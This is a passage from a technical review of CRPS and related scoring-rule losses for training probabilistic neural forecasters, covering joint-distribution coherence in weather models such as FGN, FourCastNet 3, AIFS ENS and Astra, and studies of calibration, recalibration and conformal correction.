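
The same thing can happen to a whole map. Bonev and colleagues imagine an ensemble of perfectly realistic weather maps. Shuffling the members' values separately at each grid point would turn every map into nonsense but leave the average CRPS unchanged. The NLL of the joint density would rise sharply, but computing a joint density for millions of quantities is rarely practical.

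### Why the maps can still be coherent

Google DeepMind's global weather model FGN (functional generative network) produces realistic maps although its loss does not measure how quantities vary together. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained it on the fair CRPS of two ensemble members, averaged over all locations, altitudes and variables. For each six-hour step, each member gets one vector of 32 random numbers, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers in the same way everywhere on the globe. All the variation in the 87 million output values therefore comes from these 32 numbers.

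This helps in the two-town example because the towns have similar inputs and the network applies the same weights and random numbers to both. A draw that gives rain in one town will therefore usually give rain in the other. To produce the wrong forecast, the network would have to respond in opposite ways to the same numbers in two nearly identical places. The loss wouldn't penalise this, but the network would have to learn a more complicated function. Alet and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they present as speculation, and stress that the design doesn't guarantee a good joint distribution.

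Training over several forecast steps also discourages unrealistic combinations of values to some extent. Suppose the model also predicts the next day's flow in a river that carries the rain from both towns. A member with rain in only one town leads to a medium flow, which never occurs, so the CRPS of the flow penalises the mistake. The last stages of FGN's training use up to eight steps in a row. Alet and colleagues found these stages helpful but not essential.

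"Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals" tests the joint distribution by scoring quantities that depend on several outputs at once. It compares its model with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that trains on the joint distribution directly. Both models forecast the weather of 2023 with ensembles of 56 members.

| Quantity scored | Average reduction in CRPS, FGN against GenCast |
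|---|---|
| Single grid points | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions | 8.7% |
| Maxima over regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

FGN's advantage over GenCast didn't shrink for the regional averages. It should have shrunk if FGN had gained its accuracy at single points by neglecting the joint distribution. Part of the advantage comes from size, since FGN combines four networks with about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has 57 million in total. But a reduced FGN, with one network of GenCast's width and depth and no multi-step training, still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

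Researchers outside meteorology report similar experience. In *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, Kent and Turner (2026) train networks to predict fluid flows. They acknowledge that an aggregated CRPS ignores the covariance between quantities, but note that it has worked well in practice and needs only a few samples per training case.

### Where the coherence breaks down

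Some of FGN's maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh the network uses for its internal calculations. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighbouring points to vary together in ways they don't in real weather.

The problem is more visible in FGN's successor. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) kept the point-by-point CRPS but moved to hourly forecasts on a finer grid, with points 0.1° apart for surface variables. Hexagonal patterns are most severe in the rainfall maps and in a separate output that predicts temperature and humidity at weather stations. They attribute these artefacts to the loss, because the model can improve its scores at single points by distorting the covariance.

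This station output also has members that tend to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean over the whole globe, because shared noise has tied together places that should vary separately. The marginal loss does not penalize this mistake or the opposite one in the two-town example. The model draws new random numbers every six hours, so each member's temperature can also jump from one step to the next.

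The damage depends on how people use the forecast. Rasp and colleagues found that quantiles were largely free of artefacts, except in Antarctica, and that the model's advantage in rainfall forecasts didn't shrink systematically as they pooled larger regions. The artefacts therefore matter little to a farmer who wants the probability of frost at one location. They matter more to an engineer who feeds individual members into a simulation of an electricity grid, because a sudden jump in temperature everywhere would cause a sudden jump in simulated demand.

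### The energy score

The most direct remedy is the energy score, which replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between whole vectors:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

For a single quantity, this score equals the CRPS. For several, it is strictly proper among joint distributions with a finite mean, so only the correct joint distribution minimises its expected value. In the two-town example, the correct forecast scores 3.54 and the wrong one scores 6.46.

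A more general version raises each distance to a power β. It remains strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, provided the expected distances are finite. When β is 2, the forecast's spread cancels out and leaves the squared error of its mean, which isn't strictly proper.

The energy score is much less sensitive to typical errors in correlation. Suppose two quantities each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The table compares the true distribution with a forecast that has the correct marginals but no correlation.

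| Expected loss | True distribution | No correlation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS of each quantity, summed | 1.128 | 1.128 | 0% |
| Energy score | 0.843 | 0.868 | 2.9% |
| CRPS of the sum and of the difference, added | 1.427 | 1.528 | 7.1% |
| Conditional CRPS (explained below) | 0.903 | 1.128 | 25% |

Keeping the correlation but overstating both standard deviations by 37% also raises the energy score by 2.9%. The expected NLL, however, rises by 0.51 if the forecast ignores the correlation and by only 0.17 if it overstates the spread.

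The imbalance gets worse with more quantities. With 100 quantities in 50 separate pairs like this one, ignoring all the correlations raises the energy score by only about 0.08%, while overstating every standard deviation by 37% still raises it by 2.9%. During training, gradient noise can easily hide the increase from ignoring the correlations.

This happens because the energy score equals, up to a constant, the CRPS averaged over all weighted sums of the quantities whose squared weights add up to 1. A typical weighted sum of 100 quantities mixes all 50 pairs. The correlation makes the sum more variable in pairs whose two weights have the same sign, and less variable in pairs whose weights have opposite signs. These effects nearly cancel, so a forecast without correlations gets almost every weighted sum almost right.

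As with an average of separate CRPS values, the modeller has to rescale quantities in different units first.

### The conditional CRPS

The conditional CRPS scores each quantity given the observed values of earlier ones:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(F(\,\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\,y_i\bigr)$$

In the normal example, suppose the first quantity is 1. The true distribution of the second then has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, but a forecast without correlation still gives it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected CRPS of the second quantity is 0.34 for the true distribution and 0.56 for the forecast without correlation. This gap is the whole difference in the table. The increase stays at 25% with 50 pairs, because the score compares the two members of each pair directly.

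This loss suits networks that output a multivariate normal distribution, whose conditional distributions have simple formulas, and networks that predict the quantities one after another. It doesn't suit a network that outputs samples of whole maps, because estimating the distribution in Brussels given the observed temperature in Paris would require samples that match the Paris temperature, and no sample matches it exactly.

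The order of the quantities also affects the conditional CRPS, so a different order can give a misspecified model a different optimum. The NLL can be written as a similar sum over conditional densities, but that sum is the same in every order because the densities multiply to the joint density.

### Scoring waves instead of points

Another remedy is to apply the ordinary CRPS to chosen combinations of the quantities. In the normal example, when the CRPS is applied to the sum and difference of each pair, ignoring the correlation raises the loss by 7.1%, and this percentage doesn't shrink as the number of pairs grows. But the modeller must know in advance which combinations matter.

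For a map, waves are a natural choice. Any field on a sphere is a sum of wave patterns called spherical harmonics, from patterns that span the globe to fine ripples, and each pattern has a coefficient that depends on every grid point. FourCastNet 3, the weather model of Bonev and colleagues at NVIDIA, combines the CRPS at each point with the CRPS of each coefficient:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{4\pi}\int \mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(u(x),y(x)\bigr)\,dx+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{|m|\le\ell}\mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(\hat u_{\ell m},\hat y_{\ell m}\bigr)$$

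Here u is the ensemble of predicted fields, y is the observed field, and hats mark their coefficients. The number ℓ sets the scale of the pattern, with larger values for shorter waves, and λ is the weight of the spectral term.

Google's NeuralGCM used a similar loss earlier. It combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movements with a neural network for processes the solver can't resolve, such as clouds. The spectral term in its loss filters out short waves because they are harder to predict. Bonev and colleagues report that NeuralGCM's maps are noticeably blurred at small scales, so they included all wavelengths in their own loss.

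Blurring doesn't necessarily hurt the usual scores much. NeuralGCM's average CRPS for geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, is 253.4 ten days ahead, compared with 253.6 for GenCast and 263.8 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One day ahead, NeuralGCM does worse than GenCast, scoring 22.9 compared with 20.2.

FourCastNet 3's accuracy comes close to GenCast's, and its maps stay sharp. After 15 days, the strength of its waves is still within 20% of the observed strength at every wavelength, and its forecasts remain stable for 60 days. Bonev and colleagues credit both the loss and the architecture, which uses convolutions designed for a sphere and noise fields that vary smoothly on several scales. They don't report results for a version without the spectral term, so it is unknown how much that term contributes.

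The combined loss still doesn't determine the joint distribution. A sharp weather front appears only where waves of many lengths line up, but the spectral term scores each wave separately. Shuffling each coefficient's values among the ensemble members, separately for each coefficient, would break up the fronts without changing that term. The point-by-point term restricts such rearrangements, because they usually change the distribution at individual points, but it can't exclude all of them.

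### Scales, and what ECMWF runs

A multi-scale loss separates a map into layers of coarse and fine detail and scores every point in each layer:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(B_k u,\;B_k y\bigr)$$

The operator B extracts the detail at scale k, for example by subtracting a heavily smoothed map from a lightly smoothed one. Each value in a coarse layer is a weighted average over many neighbouring points, so its CRPS depends on how the values at those points vary together. Unlike a spherical harmonic coefficient, each value is also tied to a location on the map.

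ECMWF adopted such a loss after training its first CRPS model, AIFS-CRPS, with a point-by-point one. AIFS-CRPS beat the physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times up to 15 days, but small-scale noise tended to build up as its forecasts ran. The developers had to suppress the noise by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the predicted change.

ECMWF put this kind of model into operation on 1 July 2025 under the name AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures including surface temperature. Version 2 replaced it on 12 May 2026 and is still in operation in December 2026. According to ECMWF's model description, *AIFS ENS v2*, the model produces a 15-day forecast with 51 members four times a day, at a grid spacing of about 31 km. The whole training run took about a week on 32 GPUs.

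Version 2 trains on the multi-scale loss of Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel. Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that this loss replaced the removal of fine detail. They report fewer artefacts and more realistic structures at different scales. The upgrade also changed the network's connections and imposed physical limits, such as no negative rainfall, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the loss. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes unphysical patterns that can appear beyond ten days, particularly under high terrain such as the Andes.

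Rasp and colleagues compared the live forecasts of AIFS ENS v2 and WeatherNext 3 over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3's CRPS for upper-air variables was about 10% lower in the first forecast week. The two models differ in architecture, resolution and training data, so the comparison can't show whether a multi-scale loss is better than a point-by-point one.

ECMWF also runs an experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, announced on 4 December (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). It is trained probabilistically, like AIFS ENS, but advances the weather by 24 hours at a time instead of six, so errors accumulate over fewer steps. Its grid is coarser, at about 1°. From the second week to the sixth, its probabilistic skill matches that of the physics-based ensemble, and its systematic errors are markedly smaller. It can predict the cloud patterns of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a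 band of tropical storms that drifts eastward over several weeks, about eight days further ahead.

### Letting the network choose the combinations

Waves and scales combine neighbouring values of one variable, so they don't cover relationships between variables, such as wind and pressure. Choi and Hong address this in their weather model Astra by scoring features, the intermediate values that a network computes from its inputs. One feature can depend on several variables at many locations, much as the reservoir's total depended on both towns.

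The features come from a frozen copy of Astra itself. Training generates forecasts for 6 and 12 hours ahead and feeds them to the copy as if it were about to predict a later step. Real data fill the remaining inputs. The program then feeds the copy the real weather for the same times and compares the features:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{feature}}=E_s\sum_l w_l\,\mathrm{CRPS}\bigl(\varphi_{s,l}(\hat x),\,\varphi_{s,l}(y)\bigr)$$

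Here φ is the feature map, l is the level of the network that produces it, and s is the later step, drawn at random during training. The fair CRPS estimates each term. A second part of the loss applies the almost-fair CRPS to the predicted fields themselves in five scale bands.

Astra takes the four latest states as inputs, so the two generated states also serve as inputs for forecasts up to 30 hours ahead. The model gets feedback on how its errors would affect those forecasts without having to generate them.

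Choi and Hong measured the benefit in a smaller version of Astra. Adding the feature term lowered the CRPS by 1.5% one day ahead and by 3.9% four and five days ahead. Each update takes 23% longer, but the average gain at equal training time was still 3.0%. The improvement was largest for large-scale patterns, such as those in pressure, and smallest for humidity, rainfall and surface values. These gains are averages of the ordinary CRPS at single points, so they show more accurate forecasts but don't directly measure the joint distribution.

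The table summarises how the main models generate variation and which quantities their losses score.

| Model | Source of randomness | What the CRPS scores |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Random fields | Points and longer waves |
| AIFS-CRPS | Separate noise at each internal grid point | Points |
| AIFS ENS v2 | Noise inside the network | Several scales |
| FGN | One vector of 32 numbers | Points |
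| WeatherNext 3 | One short vector, plus randomly disabled connections | Points |
| FourCastNet 3 | Smooth noise fields on several scales | Points and all waves |
| Astra | Noise that resembles real six-hour weather changes | Five scales and the network's features |

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models learn the joint distribution without a joint density or an energy score. During training, the program adds random noise to a real weather map, and the network learns to recover the original by minimising the squared error. If the noisy map shows signs of rain in one of the two towns, the best estimate for the other rises too, so the network has to learn the correlation to keep its error low. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Flow models similarly learn to move noise gradually towards realistic data.

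The drawback is that GenCast needs many network evaluations for each forecast step, while the CRPS models need one. Choi and Hong ran three models on the same GPU. The table gives the time each model took to produce one ensemble member of a 15-day forecast, and the average time per step.

| Model | Length of a step | Time for 15 days | Time per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 12 hours | 37.5 minutes | 75 s | 39.6 GiB |
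| FourCastNet 3 | 6 hours | 62 s | 1.0 s | 49.3 GiB |
| Astra | 6 hours | 36 s | 0.6 s | 19.6 GiB |

On this GPU, FourCastNet 3 was 36 times faster than GenCast for a complete forecast. Bonev and colleagues reported a factor of eight, but they compared their model on a GPU with GenCast on one of Google's chips, where it took eight minutes. Alet and colleagues also found that FGN was eight times faster than GenCast.

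A CRPS model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, since each training case needs several ensemble members. Choi and Hong note that FGN and FourCastNet 3 took more compute to train than GenCast. Astra took about a tenth as much as GenCast and was about as accurate. On a selection of upper-air variables up to ten days ahead, Astra and GenCast each had an average CRPS 7.1% below that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

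### Hybrids

Astra is a hybrid that trains first with MeanFlow for 40,000 updates, then with the CRPS losses for another 15,000. MeanFlow is a flow method that learns the average direction from noise to data over the whole path, so that one evaluation can cover the entire distance. The 3.0% gain from the feature term doesn't measure the benefit of starting with MeanFlow, because both versions in that comparison started with it.

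Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, combine the two approaches in a single loss. They noticed that CRPS-trained networks overfit when they had to predict several days ahead in one step. Their remedy gives the network a hint during training, in the form of a noisy version of the future map X:

$$X_t=(1-t)\,X+t\,\varepsilon$$

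During training, the program draws t at random between 0 and 1. When t is small, the hint nearly reveals the answer. When t = 1, the hint is pure noise, and the task is the same as in ordinary CRPS training. The network outputs several members for each hint, and the loss is their fair CRPS. To make a forecast, the user sets t = 1 and needs one network evaluation per step, as before.

Park and colleagues retrained small versions of two existing designs with and without the hints. The table gives the change in average CRPS.

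| Time covered by one step | FGN design | FourCastNet 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −0.8% | −0.1% |
| 1 day | −1.8% | −2.6% |
| 3 days | −9.4% | −8.1% |
| 5 days | −7.0% | −6.9% |

Hints give large gains when the model takes long steps, but few forecasters would use it that way. With hints, the FGN design had a normalised CRPS of 0.169 when it predicted three days ahead in one step. Without hints, it scored a better 0.142 by taking six 12-hour steps, and adding hints to those steps changed the result by only 0.1%. The method is therefore more promising for models that must take long steps than for current medium-range models.

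Training with hints did help somewhat in larger models with short steps. MOSAIC, which Park and colleagues trained from scratch, had a lower CRPS with hints in 94% of 840 combinations of variable and lead time. U-Cast, which used the hints only in a brief final stage of training, improved in 82%. The benefit was clearer on unfamiliar data. When MOSAIC started from a different weather analysis, it beat the physics-based ensemble in 87% of cases with hints and 58% without.

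Even with the hints, one-step forecasts still have the weakness of marginal scoring. At t = 1, the loss is again a sum of separate CRPS values, so any improvement in the joint distribution has to come through the weights the tasks share. Generating each forecast in several denoising steps could recover more of the joint distribution, but would be slower.

Holmberg and colleagues combine the CRPS with a variational method in their ocean model Njord. During training, an extra network takes the real next state of the ocean as input and outputs a random vector that could have produced it. Njord learns to reconstruct the whole map from this vector, while a penalty keeps the vector close to those the model will draw when forecasting. The vector enters at the coarsest level of the network and, like the shared noise in FGN, influences every output. Holmberg and colleagues add the CRPS term only in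 the last phase of training. Njord had the lowest average error for the upper ocean on a benchmark that compares forecasts with real observations, but the other machine learning models tested produced only single forecasts.

### Uses outside weather

In 2023, the statisticians Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced engression, which trains a network on the energy score to turn inputs and random noise into samples of the outcome. When the outcome is a single quantity, this is ordinary CRPS training with samples. They mainly wanted to predict beyond the range of the training data. Suppose the noise is added to the input before a curved function transforms it, and can shift the input by up to 1. If the largest training input is 5, some outcomes at that input give the function's value at 6. A model that learns the full distribution can use this information, which is lost in the averaging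 when a model predicts only the mean.

Language models usually don't need an energy score, because they choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list and can compute its probability. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), an autoencoder compresses four tokens into one vector of continuous numbers, from which it can restore the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. The language model predicts the next vector instead of choosing the next token from a list, so it needs only a quarter as many steps. It can generate sample vectors but doesn't give their probability density, so Shao and colleagues train it on the energy score. A diffusion model could also generate the vectors, but it would have to run a network repeatedly for each one, which would use up some of the time saved.

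De Bortoli and colleagues (2025) used the energy score to speed up diffusion models for image generation. An ordinary denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, which is blurry when much noise remains. Their denoiser instead samples one of these images, so the model can take larger steps and still produce sharp results. Park and colleagues based their weather method on this work, but replaced the energy score of the whole image with the CRPS of each quantity.

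## Calibration and sharpness measured in trained networks

The CRPS rewards calibration and sharpness together, so a network can lower its average loss by becoming sharper but somewhat less calibrated. A good score therefore doesn't mean that 90% of outcomes fall inside the network's 90% intervals. Researchers who checked coverage directly have found miscalibration in networks trained with the CRPS, the NLL and the pinball loss.

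### Splitting the average CRPS

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the Mean Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, split the average CRPS into miscalibration (MCB), discrimination (DSC) and uncertainty (UNC):

$$\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\mathrm{MCB}-\mathrm{DSC}+\mathrm{UNC}$$

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes, whatever the inputs. To get the other two parts, we recalibrate the forecasts, replacing each one with the actual distribution of outcomes among cases that received the same forecast. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall distribution, so it measures how well the forecasts distinguish between cases.

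A network almost never issues the same forecast twice, so we have to estimate the recalibrated forecasts. Arnold and colleagues do this by assuming that when one forecast is higher than another, its outcomes also tend to be higher. With their method, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

The simulation of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery shows how calibration and sharpness trade off. The outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and μ is itself standard normal. Suppose a half-informed forecaster knows one of two components of μ with equal variance and correctly issues a wider normal distribution, with variance 1.5. Suppose also that an overconfident forecaster knows μ exactly but states a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.

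| Forecaster | MCB | DSC | UNC | Average CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 | 90% |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 90% |
| Half-informed | 0 | 0.107 | 0.798 | 0.691 | 90% |
| Overconfident | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.610 | 59% |

The overconfident forecaster has a better CRPS than the half-informed one, although 41% of outcomes fall outside its 90% intervals. Its NLL is worse, at 2.23 against 1.62. But if it stated a standard deviation of 0.8, it would score better on both losses, even though its 90% intervals would cover only 81% of outcomes.

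### How training produces miscalibration

Strict propriety is a property of the expected loss, but training minimises the average loss over a limited number of cases. Suppose we fit a linear regression with 20 coefficients to 100 cases whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients partly fit the noise, so the training residuals have a typical size of 0.89, while errors on new outcomes at the same inputs have a typical size of 1.10. Maximum likelihood sets σ to 0.89, so the 90% intervals cover only 82% of new outcomes. Minimising the CRPS also makes the intervals too narrow.

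Zhao and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account in 81 real regression datasets. The size of the coverage errors depended most on the number of training cases and the number of cases per feature. The average CRPS was related to other properties of the data, such as how strongly the features predicted the outcome, so the intervals aren't necessarily reliable on a dataset that is easy to predict.

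A network with limited capacity also cannot reduce every error, and the CRPS penalizes miscalibration only lightly. Understating a normal forecast's σ by 20% lowers the coverage of its 90% intervals to 81% but raises the expected CRPS by only 1.1%, which a slightly better mean can offset. Because of the asymmetry that Buchweitz and colleagues proved, the penalty is smaller for forecasts that are too narrow than for those that are too wide. A wrong distribution shape can also make coverage too high or too low, as it did in Gebetsberger and colleagues' temperature forecasts.

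Early stopping usually keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss, which may not be the best calibrated. If a network started out like the half-informed forecaster and ended up like the overconfident one, its coverage would fall from 90% to 59%. Its validation CRPS would also fall, from 0.69 to 0.61, so early stopping on the CRPS would keep the later weights.

### Results on 57 tabular datasets

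In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained the same kind of network with different losses on 57 tabular datasets, with training sets of 135 to 50,000 cases. Each network had three hidden layers of 100 units, and training stopped when the validation loss had not improved for 30 epochs.

Two versions output a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained with the NLL and the other with the closed-form CRPS. A third predicted 64 quantiles and used the pinball loss. Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration by averaging the gap between each probability level and the share of PIT values below it, over five random splits of the data.

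The NLL mixture had a high calibration error on many datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, Dheur and Ben Taieb rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration on 11 of the 57 datasets. They also report a p-value of zero for most of them, which should have led to many more rejections, so the count of 11 is doubtful. Small test sets also make it harder to tell whether a model is miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 0.31/√n on n test cases. That is 0.07 for the roughly 20 test cases in the smallest dataset and 0.004 for 5,000.

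The quantile network was less well calibrated than the NLL mixture, even though its loss approximates the CRPS. The two networks differ in their output format, so the loss may not be the cause. Predicting more quantiles consistently improved calibration, CRPS and sharpness. Replacing the three-component mixture with a single normal distribution made the CRPS, NLL and sharpness much worse.

### Tuning on one score and testing on another

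Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model, changing only the loss. The model was a version of TabPFN-2.5 that its developers had further pretrained on real data. Several of the losses were energy scores with exponents β above or below 1, the value that gives the CRPS. Smaller exponents reduce the influence of large errors.

The copy tuned with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every exponent tested, while copies tuned with larger exponents often did worse than other copies on the score they were tuned for. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with the amount of training, the model's capacity and settings such as the learning rate, but their experiments can't separate these effects. They recommend treating the training score as another setting to tune.

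Such reversals arise partly because scores weight large and small errors differently. In one of their constructed examples, point forecast A is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, while point forecast B is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is wrong by 2. With β = 1, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.13. With β = 0.2, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.08. If training with a small exponent happens to find better weights overall, that model may also score better under the other exponents, but there is no theorem for predicting which exponent will do this on a given dataset.

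Landsgesell and colleagues also compared the tuned copies on ScoringBench, with at most 2,400 training and 600 test cases per fold. The table gives mean ranks on CRPS among 51 models, where lower is better.

| Fine-tuning loss | Mean rank on CRPS |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic version of the CRPS | 11.1 |
| CRPS and energy scores with β from 0.5 to 1.1 | 12–13 |
| None | 18.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 18.4 |

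The fine-tuned copy with the best CRPS was tuned on a different score, Matheson and Winkler's variant with a logarithmic penalty at each threshold instead of a squared one. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the binned form of the NLL, didn't improve the rank. But the model's pretraining had already used that loss, so the comparison doesn't show how two networks trained from scratch with the two losses would compare.

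The differences were consistent across datasets but very small. Landsgesell and colleagues classify the effect sizes of all these copies, relative to the best model on the benchmark, as negligible. Rankings can still change a lot depending on which score is used. In a 2013 study of probability forecasts for categories, Merkle and Steyvers found that rankings by the Brier score and the logarithmic score had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

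### Foundation models with similar coverage

Zhao and colleagues tested seven tabular foundation models that output predictive distributions, giving each up to 5,000 training cases per dataset. The models' 90% intervals generally covered close to 90% of outcomes. TabICLv2, trained on the pinball loss, was close to the target, while TabPFN-2.5, trained with cross-entropy, covered slightly too few outcomes. Neither loss stands out as the safe choice for coverage. Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) covered far too few outcomes, despite having the widest intervals.

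Landsgesell and colleagues found worse calibration than Zhao and colleagues did. They took the absolute coverage error in each fold before averaging, so intervals too wide on one dataset couldn't cancel out intervals too narrow on another. TabICL's coverage was again close to the target, but most of the other baseline models had large errors, especially for 60% intervals. Zhao and colleagues reported medians and tested only levels from 80% to 95%, which may explain much of the disagreement.

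TabPFN-3.5 led Zhao and colleagues' ranking on CRPS, but Causilo led on the calibration measures. Averaging the predictions of 32 ensemble members, rather than using a single member, improved the median CRPS of all seven models but improved the calibration of the PIT values for only three.

### Emulators of physical systems

An emulator is a network that imitates a computationally demanding simulation. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared CRPS training with flow matching, a common way to train flow models. The comparison used four simulated systems on a 64 by 64 grid, with 200 or 240 training simulations per system. The emulators predicted the next four states from a single state.

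The CRPS model produced eight members per training case and used the almost-fair score. The flow model worked on a compressed version of the fields and took 50 steps to generate each sample. Each model had about 80 million parameters and a training limit of 94 GPU-hours. The coverage error in the table is the average absolute gap between nominal and actual coverage, for intervals from 5% to 95%.

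| System | Coverage error, CRPS training | Coverage error, flow matching | CRPS of the CRPS model relative to the flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Rising smoke | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Two reacting chemicals | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| Quantum fluid stirred by a laser | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

CRPS training gave much better coverage on two systems and slightly worse coverage on the other two. The coverage errors are large. Nominal levels average 50%, so an error of 0.28 from undercoverage means the intervals contained only about 22% of outcomes on average. On the swirling fluid, the CRPS model had a 32% lower CRPS but twice the coverage error, although coverage on this system varied noticeably between training runs.

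When the emulators ran for 100 steps on their own predictions, coverage usually got worse with time under both methods, and the advantage of CRPS training became more consistent. Much of flow matching's disadvantage came from the compression. Without it, flow matching's coverage was comparable to that of CRPS training, but generating samples at full resolution often takes too much computation for larger problems. CRPS-trained emulators worked about equally well with and without compression. They also generated samples over 40 times faster than flow matching, at about 15 milliseconds each.

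### When coverage worsens as the loss falls

In some of the CRPS runs, coverage got worse while the validation loss kept falling. Greenbury and colleagues describe this as consistent with a drift towards the behaviour of the mean absolute error, which does not reward spread. These simulations are deterministic, so a perfect emulator's ensemble members would be identical. As the network fits the training simulations more closely, the spread of its members can shrink faster than its errors on new simulations.

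Greenbury and colleagues therefore didn't choose the weights with the lowest validation CRPS. They saved checkpoints, meaning copies of the weights from different points in training, and kept the one with the best Winkler score. This score is the width of a prediction interval plus a penalty for each miss:

$$W_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\bigl(\text{distance from the outcome to the interval}\bigr)$$

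Here l and u are the ends of the interval and 1 − α is its nominal coverage. An outcome 1 unit outside a 90% interval adds 20 to the score, compared with 4 for a 50% interval.

The CRPS already contains these scores. Pairing the pinball losses at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 gives

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_0^1\frac{\alpha}{2}\,W_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

so the CRPS gives the 90% interval a weight of 0.05 and the 50% interval a weight of 0.25. Greenbury and colleagues averaged the Winkler score over several levels, which removes this preference for narrow intervals.

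| Forecaster | CRPS | Winkler score, 50% interval | Winkler score, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-informed | 0.69 | 3.11 | 5.05 |
| Overconfident | 0.61 | 2.70 | 6.27 |

The half-informed forecaster has the better average of the two Winkler scores, but the overconfident one has the better CRPS and the better Winkler score for the 50% interval alone. The choice of interval levels therefore affects which forecaster is selected. In Greenbury and colleagues' experiments, selecting checkpoints by the Winkler score gave coverage comparable to or better than selecting by the validation loss. This requires no extra training because the training loss stays the same.

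### Recalibration on held-out data

Recalibration corrects a trained network's probabilities without changing its weights. The modeller sets aside some data, computes the PIT value of each held-out outcome, and finds the share of these values below each level. For the overconfident forecaster, 20.5% of outcomes fall below the stated 5% quantile, so recalibration relabels that value as the 20.5% quantile. Doing this at every level recovers the ideal forecast and lowers the average CRPS from 0.610 to 0.564. The half-informed forecaster is already calibrated, so its CRPS stays at 0.691.

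Dheur and Ben Taieb used 15% of each dataset to recalibrate the networks. Recalibration significantly improved calibration whichever loss the networks had been trained on, and did so more than penalties added during training. But it also made the NLL worse. The simplest correction is a step function, which leaves the forecast without a density, so its NLL is infinite. Joining the steps with straight lines gives a very uneven density and increased the NLL substantially. A smooth curve increased it much less, but for the mixture trained on the CRPS, it gave a significantly worse CRPS than the other two corrections.

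Recalibrating on the training data rather than on held-out data lets the network train on 80% of the data instead of 65%. In the experiments, this made forecasts sharper but worsened calibration. Overfitting would explain the worse calibration, because an overfitted network's PIT values on the training data make it look better calibrated than it is on new data.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals or quantiles so that they reach a chosen coverage. To adjust a network's 0.9 quantile with 99 held-out cases, the modeller subtracts each case's predicted quantile from its outcome, sorts the differences and adds the 90th smallest to every future prediction. If a new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its outcome falls below the adjusted quantile with probability 90%, even if the network is badly wrong. Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that a slightly modified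 form of PIT recalibration is a special case of this method, so it has the same guarantee. They suggest this is why both methods calibrate so well.

For the quantile network, the conformal correction was significantly better than penalties on both calibration and CRPS. But it guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. For example, intervals with 90% coverage overall could cover 100% of outcomes in one half of the data and 80% in the other.

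Zhao and colleagues tested nine conformal methods for this weakness by finding a slice of the feature space with poor coverage and measuring coverage there on separate data. BART, an older tree-based model, produced intervals that were too wide. A standard conformal correction made them considerably narrower and brought coverage close to the 90% target. The foundation models were already close to the target and changed little. In the worst slice, coverage often fell after the correction, most of all for BART. None of the nine methods consistently solved the problem, including those that adapt the correction to the inputs, and a few sometimes returned infinitely wide intervals.

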